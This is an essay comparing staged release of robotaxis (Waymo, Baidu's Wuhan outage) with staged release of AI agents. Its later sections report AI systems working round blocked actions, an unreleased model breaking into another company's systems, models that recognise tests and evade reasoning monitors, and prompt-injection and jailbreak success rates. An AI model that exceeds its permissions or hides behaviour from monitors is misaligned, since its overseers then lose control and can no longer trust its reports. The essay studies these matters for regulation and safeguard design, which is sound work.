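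The DMV therefore needs to know how many *different* closures the cars have driven past, as well as how many times they have done so. A thousand trips past the same set of cones on US 101 mostly show that the software can handle those cones.

### Better evidence before the next return

Simulation is the cheapest way to start testing the fix. Waymo has at least 16 incursions from April, May and November to replay. If the car still enters the closure, the fix has failed and needs no road test. Engineers can then move the cones, change the lighting, hide a sign behind a truck and run thousands of variations.

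A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the engineers choose the variations. After April they could have tested many kinds of missed ramp sign without testing a car that squeezes between cones to avoid something else. The DMV's outside experts could reduce this problem by writing some scenarios themselves and keeping them secret until the test, so that Waymo couldn't tune the software to them.

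The tests should also count unnecessary braking, because an update could eliminate every incursion and still make the cars more dangerous. The June update made the cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. If the next update makes them even more cautious, they may brake for a stray cone on an open freeway, where the driver behind is travelling at 65 mph.

Supervised cars on real freeways can encounter closure arrangements that nobody thought to simulate. Highway crews plan many closures in advance, so Waymo can send cars to them instead of waiting to come across them by chance. If 50 supervised cars each passed 20 closures a night, Waymo would collect 30,000 encounters in 30 nights, though many would be repeats.

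Safety drivers make these results harder to interpret. A careful driver will take over well before the cones, so nobody sees what the software would have done. Engineers can estimate that by simulating the drive from the moment of the takeover. If the simulated car enters the closure, the case should count as an error. Since Waymo would have a strong interest in the result, someone outside the company should check a sample of those decisions.

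The DMV could then use its existing measures to let driverless cars return in steps. For example, it could start with a few cars on a few freeways and raise the limit only after an agreed number of clean encounters at an agreed number of different closures. After any incursion, it would move the fleet back a step.

Waymo returned in steps in July, starting in Phoenix and expecting to reopen the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days. A few days in one city could reveal an obvious error in the new software, but couldn't provide close to 30,000 encounters. The May failures had also happened in the Bay Area, not Phoenix.

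The June fix was also supposed to keep cars out of construction zones and to slow them down if they entered one anyway. These two functions need separate tests. On 5 November the fix failed to keep cars out. To find out whether it also failed to slow them down, the DMV should ask for their speeds inside the closure. A car that creeps to a stop among the cones is still a serious nuisance, but it is much less dangerous than one that drives through at full speed.

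### The fix for school buses

Waymo's earlier recall for school buses raises the same difficulty. Drivers must generally wait while a school bus has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while its arm was still out. Waymo discovered this through its own monitoring, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The recall covered software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the 5 November release.

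Those dates suggest that a routine update introduced the fault, and that cars ran the affected versions on public roads for 11 weeks. California's permit rules would not have caught the fault, because software updates don't need new approval.

Austin, Texas, also reported Waymo cars failing to stop properly for school buses, and the violations continued after the recall. Both NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. The later violations show that the fix was incomplete, though the cars may have been making the mistake less often than before.

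To find out, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the change. Even then, a real improvement is hard to confirm when there are few violations. If the cars committed 12 violations before an update and 6 over the same number of encounters afterwards, there would be about a 12% chance of a fall at least that large even if the update had made no difference.

School buses are easier to test than freeway closures in almost every other way. A district can park a bus on a closed road, put out the stop arm and send cars past it from every direction, all day. It also knows where and when its buses stop, and cameras on the buses can record the cars that pass them. Officials can therefore count errors without relying on Waymo, although they still need Waymo to report how many stopped buses its cars encountered. For construction zones, highway crews and police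 could provide a similar check by reporting every incursion they see.

By June 2026, Waymo had already declared its school-bus fault fixed and then seen more violations, which should have made everyone more cautious about the freeway recall. Recognising every temporary arrangement of signs, arms and cones is difficult, so the repeated violations don't show that Waymo's engineers were careless. But they gave regulators a good reason to ask for evidence from the road before accepting the next fix.

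### Was it an "imminent hazard"?

Waymo replied to the DMV that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also called them "largely isolated", according to Potter. Waymo has a strong overall safety record.

The overall record doesn't help much here, because it leaves out freeways, and even a good freeway average could hide this failure.

The lack of injuries is relevant but weak evidence of safety. Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway lanes at least 16 times since April. Even if nobody was hurt in any of those cases, the chance of an injury per incursion could be as high as 17%, treating the 16 as independent. The true figure is probably much lower, but luck could explain the lack of injuries in so few cases, and a car that hits a construction worker at freeway speed is likely to kill them.

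It is hard to call the incidents "isolated" when they happened in April, May and November, and the last followed a recall meant to prevent them. The DMV based its finding on the recurrence, and in its statement to KQED it cited "recurring incursions" into active zones with workers and equipment present. A first incursion might have justified only a warning and a request for data, but the November one came after the company had declared the problem fixed, so nobody could predict when the next would happen.

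The restriction could, however, cause more harm than it prevents if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, because some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now drive or take a taxi with a human driver. Nobody can check whether the cars are safer there until separate freeway figures are available.

On balance, the DMV made the right decision. It acted on a specific, repeated failure that put workers at risk, and it stopped only the kind of driving in which that failure had occurred. Most passengers had longer journeys as a result, and the company could keep testing on freeways with a person ready to take over.

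The timing is easier to criticise. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after its cars entered the construction lanes. In November, its national pause began the same day as the DMV's order, six days after the incident on US 101. Six days is a long time for a hazard the DMV considered imminent, although the department presumably needed some of it to establish what had happened.

The order took effect on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it for another six days, until the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it on 17 November, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). In 2023 the DMV announced Cruise's suspension on the day it imposed it.

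The delay probably didn't put anyone in greater danger, because Waymo had already stopped its public freeway rides. But for those six days, construction crews didn't know that the state had found a hazard to them, and officials in Arizona, Florida and Texas couldn't learn of the finding from any public announcement. California's rules require a company to notify only the owners of the affected cars of a restriction and the reason for it. Waymo owns all of its cars, so the rules didn't require it to notify anyone else.

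## What happens when a whole fleet stops at once?

Waymo's freeway failures involved at most seven cars on any one day. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

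Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said the doors did open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Estimates of the longest wait range from 90 minutes to nearly two hours.

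The help system also failed some passengers. One saw a message promising staff within five minutes, waited ten, then reached an agent who blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out. Another told reporters that the emergency button kept cutting off and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A service agent was still denying any knowledge of a wider problem when City News Service published *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

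The outage may not have stopped every car. Caixin puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles in late 2024, so 100 stopped cars would be less than a tenth of it. The rest may have been in depots, or the officer's count may have been low. If some cars kept driving, it would help to know what the stopped ones had in common.

### Nobody has published the cause

The police statement gave the cause only as a suspected "system failure". On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. Five months later, Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). No official finding seems to have come out since.

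The usual explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were as a precaution. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a contributor's article on 凤凰网, states this as fact, and it fits what the service agent told the passenger. This explanation is plausible, but a faulty update or bad data from a working server could look much the same to someone on the street.

Baidu told its investors very little about the outage. In its first-quarter results in May, Baidu (2026) described an "outstanding safety record" and did not mention the outage. On the earnings call that day, chief executive Robin Li referred only to "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026). Driverless rides fell from 3.2 million in the first quarter to about 1 million in the second. In August, Baidu (2026) attributed the drop to "regulatory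 considerations" in certain cities and said it had carried out a systematic review, but did not say what the review had found.

### What China paused

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan. Two weeks later, the ministries for industry, public security and transport met to order nationwide checks. Local authorities had to assess their own test programmes, supervise safety more closely and improve their emergency response, according to the official notice, *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026).

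That notice doesn't mention a pause on permits. Bloomberg first reported the pause on 29 April, citing unnamed sources. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) carried the report, which Reuters could not immediately verify. According to Bloomberg, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. Services that already had permits could continue, and both Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally. Baidu's Wuhan service stayed shut while local officials investigated. Baidu later mentioned several affected cities, which suggests that it cut back elsewhere in China too.

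The authorities began issuing permits again in July. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says that approvals gradually resumed in some cities after the authorities completed an industry-wide review in late June. One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Shenzhen had just relaxed its own rules on driverless cars, so that permit may reflect local policy as well as the end of the national pause. The authorities have not published their terms for resuming approvals, and it isn't clear whether companies had to pass a particular test.

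Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers. By August the public could order them in three districts away from the busy centre, though FintecDaily reports that users in one of them struggled to get a car. The staged return looks sensible, but nobody has said what evidence Baidu must supply before its cars go back to the centre.

In the meantime Baidu expanded abroad. It received Hong Kong's first permits for fully driverless testing in June, and in July it began driverless commercial service in Dubai and road tests in London. The outage, the largest known failure of its system, had no public explanation. Unless Baidu explained it privately, officials in those places were judging the system without one.

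### San Francisco's dark traffic signals

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic. The cars could still drive and were still connected to the company. Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road.

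Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis needs one minute of human help every two hours. That keeps about eight people busy on average, and a team of 15 would rarely leave a car waiting. If a power cut makes all 1,000 cars need help at about the same time, the same team would take about 67 minutes to help them all. Helping them all within five minutes would take 200 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

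Waymo promised to work more closely with the city on emergencies, but its main change was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and ask staff for confirmation less often. If only one car in 20 had to ask, the 15 staff could answer them all in under four minutes. But nobody checks the decisions the cars now make alone. Even if all 7,000 crossings went well, they would only rule out an error rate above about 1 in 2,300, and staff had confirmed some of them, so not all of them show how the cars perform alone.

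### The same rate, very different outages

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables many units that would otherwise fail separately. This can happen wherever many copies of the same system are running, including copies of an AI model. The table compares two fleets of 1,000 cars. In the first, each car has a 0.1% chance of stopping in any hour, independently of the others. In the second, cars never stop individually, but a fault stops all of them about once every 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

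| | Cars stop independently | All cars stop together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given car stops in a given hour | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average number of stops per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Most hours | 0 to 2 stops | No stops |
| Worst hour in six weeks | About 5 stops | 1,000 stops |

If both fleets drive the same distance, they have the same rate of stops per mile, so a regulator who sees only that rate can't tell them apart. The fleets differ in variance, which measures how far the number of stops in an hour strays from the average. For *N* cars that each stop with probability *p*, the variance is *Np*(1 − *p*) if they stop independently and *N*²*p*(1 − *p*) if they all stop together. That is about 1 for the first fleet and 999 for the second. The first fleet would have ten or more cars stop in the same hour only about once in a thousand years.

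Disruption also grows faster than the number of cars. A crew that takes half an hour to clear a car can easily keep up if one car stops every hour. If 1,000 cars stopped at once, twenty such crews would need 25 hours to clear them, plus the time lost driving through the traffic jam those cars had caused.

Baidu's own figures show that a rate can hide an outage. The company reports one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million driverless kilometres, a measure that excludes cars that simply stop. Including the stops wouldn't help much. Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million driverless kilometres by the middle of 2026, so the 100 stops in Wuhan add only one per 2.4 million kilometres, or 1.5 million miles. Cruise needed a retrieval every 30,000 miles in June 2023, so Baidu's record would look excellent by comparison, even though it includes the worst known night in the industry.

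In November, Li said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if he is right about crashes, the whole fleet could still stop again.

Fleets have both ordinary failures and fleet-wide outages, and a company can improve its average stop rate by fixing only the ordinary failures. Suppose 1% of a car's stops come from fleet-wide outages and the company eliminates 90% of the rest. The car's overall stop rate falls by 89%, but fleet-wide outages are as frequent as before.

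Driving provides evidence about these outages more slowly than it does about crashes. By the 3/*n* rule, a company needs three years without a fleet-wide outage to show with 95% confidence that such outages happen less than once a year. A fleet of 10,000 cars needs the same three years as a fleet of 100, because the cars share one system and an hour of driving counts as one hour of testing it, however many cars are on the road. The company will have replaced much of its software by then. Regulators therefore have to rely more on deliberate tests and on limiting how many cars one fault can stop.

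### What should a permit require?

Fleet caps should limit how many cars a single fault can stop. If a city's crews can clear 40 stopped cars an hour and the city can tolerate two hours of blocked roads, that limit is 80 cars. California can now cap a company's fleet, but the company's cars could share servers and a mobile network with other fleets, and a power cut can stop several companies' cars at once. A company that splits its fleet between separate servers and networks could reasonably ask for a higher cap if it shows that one half keeps driving when the other loses its connection. The split wouldn't help if both halves ran the same faulty software.

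**Companies should try updates on a few cars first.** If a new version stops every car within an hour, trying it on 10 cars strands 10 instead of 1,000. Subtler faults take longer to find. To rule out a fault that stops each car about once every 1,000 hours, the 10 cars would have to run for 300 hours, or 12.5 days, without a stop. Companies should release server changes gradually too, since one server can affect every car. But a small trial can't reveal a fault that appears only when thousands of cars connect at once, which may be what Li meant by complexities at larger scale. Engineers have to simulate the full load to find such faults.

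Regulators should ask how fast staff answer in the slowest hour, as well as on average over the month. San Francisco's transport agency asked for monthly averages, which could look excellent even in a month with a disastrous blackout. Regulators should also check that passengers' emergency calls don't depend on the same servers as the cars, or the help line may fail when many passengers need it at once. California's new reports on immobilised cars will at least record when several get stuck together.

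**Tests of lost communications** are the most direct check. Officials can cut a car's connection without warning and watch what it does, first on a closed road and later on public streets with safety drivers. They should then cut off many cars together and reconnect them all, because a rush of returning cars can overload the servers again. In June, drafters in China finished a mandatory national standard that would require a car's onboard system to handle lost communications without leaving the problem to remote staff, the 凤凰网 contributor reports.

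A car that loses only its connection can still detect the road, so it should usually pull over or finish a short trip rather than stop in the traffic lane. The Cruise car in October 2023 should have stayed where it was, because it had hit a woman and lost track of her. If the Wuhan fault also disabled the cars' sensors or driving software, stopping at once may have been the best option, which is another reason to publish the cause.

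### Was it fair to pause every company?

In April, officials had good reasons to consider other companies as well as Baidu. They may not have known the cause, and other companies' cars also depend on remote support and can stop in a lane when something goes wrong. Each car a company adds could make its next outage larger. The pause limited that growth but let other companies' existing services continue, so their passengers lost little.

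Pony.ai and WeRide, however, lost about three months of expansion because of a competitor's failure. If one company's mistake can freeze everyone's permits, each company gains less from being careful. The pause also kept rivals from adding cars to win over Baidu's customers. It was a rather blunt precaution, too, because it left the other fleets' existing cars on the road, where they could have stopped at any time if they shared the fault. Without a shared fault, there was little reason to keep those fleets from growing.

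Freezing growth for a few weeks was reasonable while the cause was unknown. After that, it would have been fairer to let each company resume expanding once it passed a test of how its cars handle lost communications, which need not take three months. The authorities may have done something like this privately, since permits returned gradually.

The silence about the cause of the Wuhan outage is harder to defend. When Waymo recalled its cars because of a fault involving construction zones, its public filing described the fault in enough detail for competitors to check their own software. China held back the whole industry after the outage, but no one has yet published a finding that Baidu's rivals could use to check their cars.

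## Can general-purpose AI agents be released in stages?

Developers also release their strongest AI agents in steps, but they mostly choose the steps and their timing themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent an early version of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it released the next version in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, while anyone could use Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards. Fable 5 passes requests on some subjects to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that by November, organisations doing security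 or biomedical work could apply for the latest Mythos through verification programmes.

OpenAI works in a similar way. It began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It gives unrestricted use of its models' hacking abilities only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes earlier steps inside the company, where a model stays in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) during research and staff then use it under close monitoring before it is released.

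Robotaxi companies expand mainly by adding roads and hours, while companies that release general-purpose AI agents expand mainly by adding users, because much of the danger they worry about comes from what a user might ask for. An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for, and vetting users does little to prevent that.

### Who decides that a model is ready?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

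Reaching a threshold doesn't keep a model off the market. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI called the models' safeguards its strongest yet in their system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests and safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). It had been rewriting its safety framework since August, when it found that Astra might be Critical and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also paused its largest planned run of one kind of training (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

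The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to California's vocabulary. It calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. Anthropic doesn't use the term in the same way, but its *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. One of the report's eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive, undetected faults in their goals. Four narrower claims support it, including one about experience with earlier models and one about tests of the current ones.

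Since April 2026, a trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request external review of these reports. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, found that the reports rely largely on self-reporting.

The numerical cutoffs used in release decisions are also hard to find. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of Anthropic's November system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants to know which biology result would have led to a different answer. Waymo's public account of its release process also lacks such cutoffs.

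### Translating the stages

| For a robotaxi | For an agent |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The tools, data and accounts it may use, for which users, with limits on spending and running time |
| Safety driver | A person who approves its actions |
| Remote assistance | Staff who answer when it asks for help |
| Minimal risk condition | Stopping with the work in a state that someone else can safely pick up |
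| Test miles | Completed tasks, counted separately according to what is at stake |
| Permit modification | Approval for a new model version, tool or spending limit |

In one respect, the limits on an agent's domain can be firmer than those on a car's. Waymo's software has to recognise the edge of its territory, but an agent without the bank password can't make a payment, however badly it misjudges its task. This limit works less well if the agent has a very general tool, such as a command line or a web browser. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules in effect let it run any program.

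Open-ended tasks cause a subtler problem, because an agent that can't do something one way may find another. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full control of the account. An automated check stopped both actions. Each tool had a legitimate use, so a list of permitted tools would not have been enough. The limits also have to cover effects, such as data leaving the company, and a person or a system has to judge whether a given action would have such an effect.

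A mile is a crude unit, but it means roughly the same thing in every car, whereas an agent's "task" might be looking up a phone number or deleting a database. If 9,900 of an agent's first 10,000 tasks are searches and 100 are payments, a clean record can rule out only payment failure rates above about 3%. Evidence therefore has to be counted separately for each kind of consequential action, just as a robotaxi regulator needs to count the construction zones cars have driven through instead of miles.

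General-purpose agents also lack a settled human benchmark. Police reports and insurance claims can be used to estimate how often people crash, but few employers know how often their staff pay the wrong supplier or leak a file. Researchers could compare error rates in a narrow job by giving people and agents the same work. This would be much harder for an agent that does many kinds of tasks.

Some people obstruct robotaxis for fun, but most road users aren't trying to make the software fail. AI agents face deliberate attacks through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Anthropic commissioned a test in which 72 such attacks were each tried ten times. None succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models with an automated check switched on. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6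 Sol with a comparable check.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. If repeating an attack always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 trials, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Both figures apply to attacks like those in the test, which the testers had optimised against an older Claude model. A real attacker can keep trying new attacks and, if one works, use it against every company that runs the same agent.

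**New versions.** California lets robotaxi companies update their driving software without new approval. That would be a bigger gap for agents, because a new model can have abilities its predecessor lacked, and its safeguards may work less well. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to *jailbreak*, or talk into ignoring their rules, and had to adjust what they refuse. A developer may also change what a model is allowed to do at the same time. Fable 5.1 arrived with permission to look for security flaws in source code at every level of access, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If misuse had then risen, it would have been hard to tell whether the new model or the new permission was the cause.

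The comparison with robotaxis fails once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Waymo can take every car off the freeways in a day, and OpenAI or Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on servers they control. But once people have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies or restrict what their owners do with them. A developer can still go through stages first by offering the model only on its own servers, but it can't reverse publication, so publishing should require stronger evidence than the earlier stages.

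### Approvers who stop reading

Human approval has some of the worst evidence behind it, even though it looks like the easiest part of the comparison to carry over from robotaxis to AI agents. Claude Code used to ask users before most actions that could cause harm, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic wanted to know whether users were reading the requests, so a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was an ordinary programming study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

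Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. A separate classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110, while interrupting someone for every request. A company that adds such an approver to a good automated check gets little more protection than the check alone provides, even if it describes the result as two layers.

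Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. The study also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, and people will soon be tempted to turn off a check that blocks too much. Even so, the finding would have to be very wrong for routine approval to look like a strong safeguard. Doing better than people who click "yes" without reading is also a low benchmark.

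Anthropic made the automated check the default for many users in August. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. This automatically reduces the agent's autonomy a little, but it hands control to someone who may not be paying attention. The user might pay more attention to an unusual interruption than to frequent routine requests.

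People seem to review an agent's plans more closely than its individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people's time is better spent on a few decisions about whole plans than on hundreds about single commands.

Newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting an agent is closer to what a safety driver does than approving each action in advance. But it helps only if someone is watching, and an agent can delete a file or send an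 email before anyone can object. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What 10,000 clean tasks would show

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate of serious failure is probably below 0.03%. At 10 million tasks a day, that limit would still allow up to 3,000 serious failures a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the agent would have to complete 30 million tasks without a serious failure.

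Agents can collect that evidence much faster than cars can. If *n* tasks have gone well and the developer lets the agent do *R* tasks a day, the limit on serious failures is 3*R*/*n* a day. The limit stays at or below three as long as *R* is no larger than *n*. A developer could therefore start at 10,000 tasks a day, double the volume daily while nothing went wrong, and pass 10 million on the eleventh day.

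Developers shouldn't expand that fast, because the calculation assumes that everyone learns of a failure on the day it happens. A car crash is usually obvious, but a company might not notice a duplicate payment until it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month, and a security hole in a program can go unnoticed for years. Tasks whose results nobody has checked yet shouldn't count as free of failures, so for many agents the pace of a staged release should depend on how long mistakes take to discover.

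### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, because tests often look artificial and its training data includes a great deal about how developers test AI.

OpenAI found more signs of this *evaluation awareness* in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and found that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Anthropic's risk report lists as one limit of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems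 are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but a clean result is then much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. If a model recognised 90% of its 10,000 test tasks, only the other 1,000 would clearly show how it acts when it treats the consequences as real. The upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, or up to 30,000 failures a day at 10 million daily tasks. Nobody can make this correction precisely, because a model may recognise a test without any mention of it in its output.

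Models also help build the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, reports that developers used two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, to debug the systems that evaluated those same models. The paper warns that a model with bad goals could sabotage the tests. An honest mistake in the debugging could also do damage if it made the model's weaknesses harder to see.

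Staged release partly addresses the concern that an agent may find a test setting artificial, because it gathers evidence from real work, starting with a few customers, tight limits and good logs. But it assumes that an agent's behaviour with little access predicts its behaviour with more. That is reasonable for a car, which can't detect which permit it is driving under, but a model could in principle behave well until it had more access. There's no good evidence that released models plan on this timescale, but good behaviour in the lower stages can't rule it out, so the developer still needs hard limits and outside monitoring at the top stage.

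### Should agents need a permit?

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, compared language models with driving software. She argued that both make statistical guesses without understanding the situation, that their failures are hard to predict, and that maintaining an AI system matters as much as building it. Her last point has held up especially well, because many of the robotaxi failures came from an update or persisted after one.

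*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It suggests that an outside body could certify the level at which an agent may run, which would supply one part of a permit system. The scale is easier to understand than a list of technical settings. But like the levels of driving automation, it describes the role a person is supposed to play, which may differ from what the person does. For example, an approver who refuses only 5% of dangerous commands is effectively an observer.

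US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in September 2025 by proposing a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to go through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them.

Delay is the most obvious objection. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, gaps of 84 and 69 days. A 90-day review of each of the first two versions would have ended after its replacement was ready. It would have delayed improved safeguards along with new abilities. There may also be too few qualified reviewers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers already struggling with the pace of releases and the cost of computing. A permit office with too few reviewers would have long queues or, like the CPUC in 2023, mostly check that the paperwork was complete.

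Permits could also protect the largest companies, which can spread the cost of an application over millions of customers. Users would also lose some of the benefits of agents. Anthropic's business customers who switched to the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes. Keen programmers were probably more likely to switch, so the check may not have caused all of that increase, but making people approve every command wastes time and gives little protection.

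These objections are strong against requiring a permit for every new model, but much weaker against requiring one for particular powers, such as moving money, changing hospital records or running commands on live infrastructure. A small company whose agent drafts emails would need no permit, because people can read a draft before they send it. A company could release a new model version with the same powers after standard tests, and would need a full review only to add another power. The permit could also apply to whoever runs the agent, which would cover at least the law-abiding users of open-weight models.

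The alternative is to trust developers to keep their own promises, which have turned out to be flexible. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy accepts responsibility for moving it away from hard commitments, but points out that the company had always been able to revise them. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Both positions are reasonable for a company with competitors. They are also a good argument for having a regulator decide when the stakes are high, since it can hold every competitor to the same condition.

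A recent pause at the AI Security Institute shows what such a condition might look like. In August the institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. It promised three changes before restarting: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing. Publishing the conditions in advance was good practice. But all three conditions called for putting a fix in place, which is different from showing that it works, as Waymo found on US 101.

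### An illustration: an agent that pays invoices

The following stages are invented, and a real business would need to adjust the numbers. A company receives 3,000 invoices a month and wants an agent to pay them. A serious error means paying the wrong account, paying twice or overpaying by more than $50.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
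| 1. Shadow | Read live invoices and propose payments, while staff pay them as before | 3,000 invoices without a serious error; all 300 planted fakes caught | Not applicable |
| 2. Approval | Prepare payments that a person must release | 3,000 more proposals without a serious error, judged before the approver corrects them; the approver catches at least 27 of 30 planted errors | Proposing to pay a planted fake |
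| 3. Small payments | Pay up to $500 alone, and $20,000 a day in total, to existing suppliers whose bank details haven't changed | 6,000 such payments without a serious error, after the accounts are reconciled | Any serious error, or any attempt to get round a limit |
| 4. Larger payments | Pay up to $5,000 alone, and $100,000 a day in total, to the same suppliers | No further stage | The same, or accounts more than a day behind |

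At no stage can the agent add a supplier, change bank details or raise its own limits. People hold the passwords for those.

The 6,000 error-free proposals from the first two stages put the error rate below about 0.05%. If the agent then pays 2,000 small invoices a month, the company should expect at most one bad payment a month, costing up to $500 if the whole payment is lost. This assumes that small invoices are no harder than the rest. Stage 3 takes about three months to produce its 6,000 payments. At stage 4 the agent might pay 2,800 invoices a month, and the company should then expect at most 1.4 bad payments a month, costing up to $7,000.

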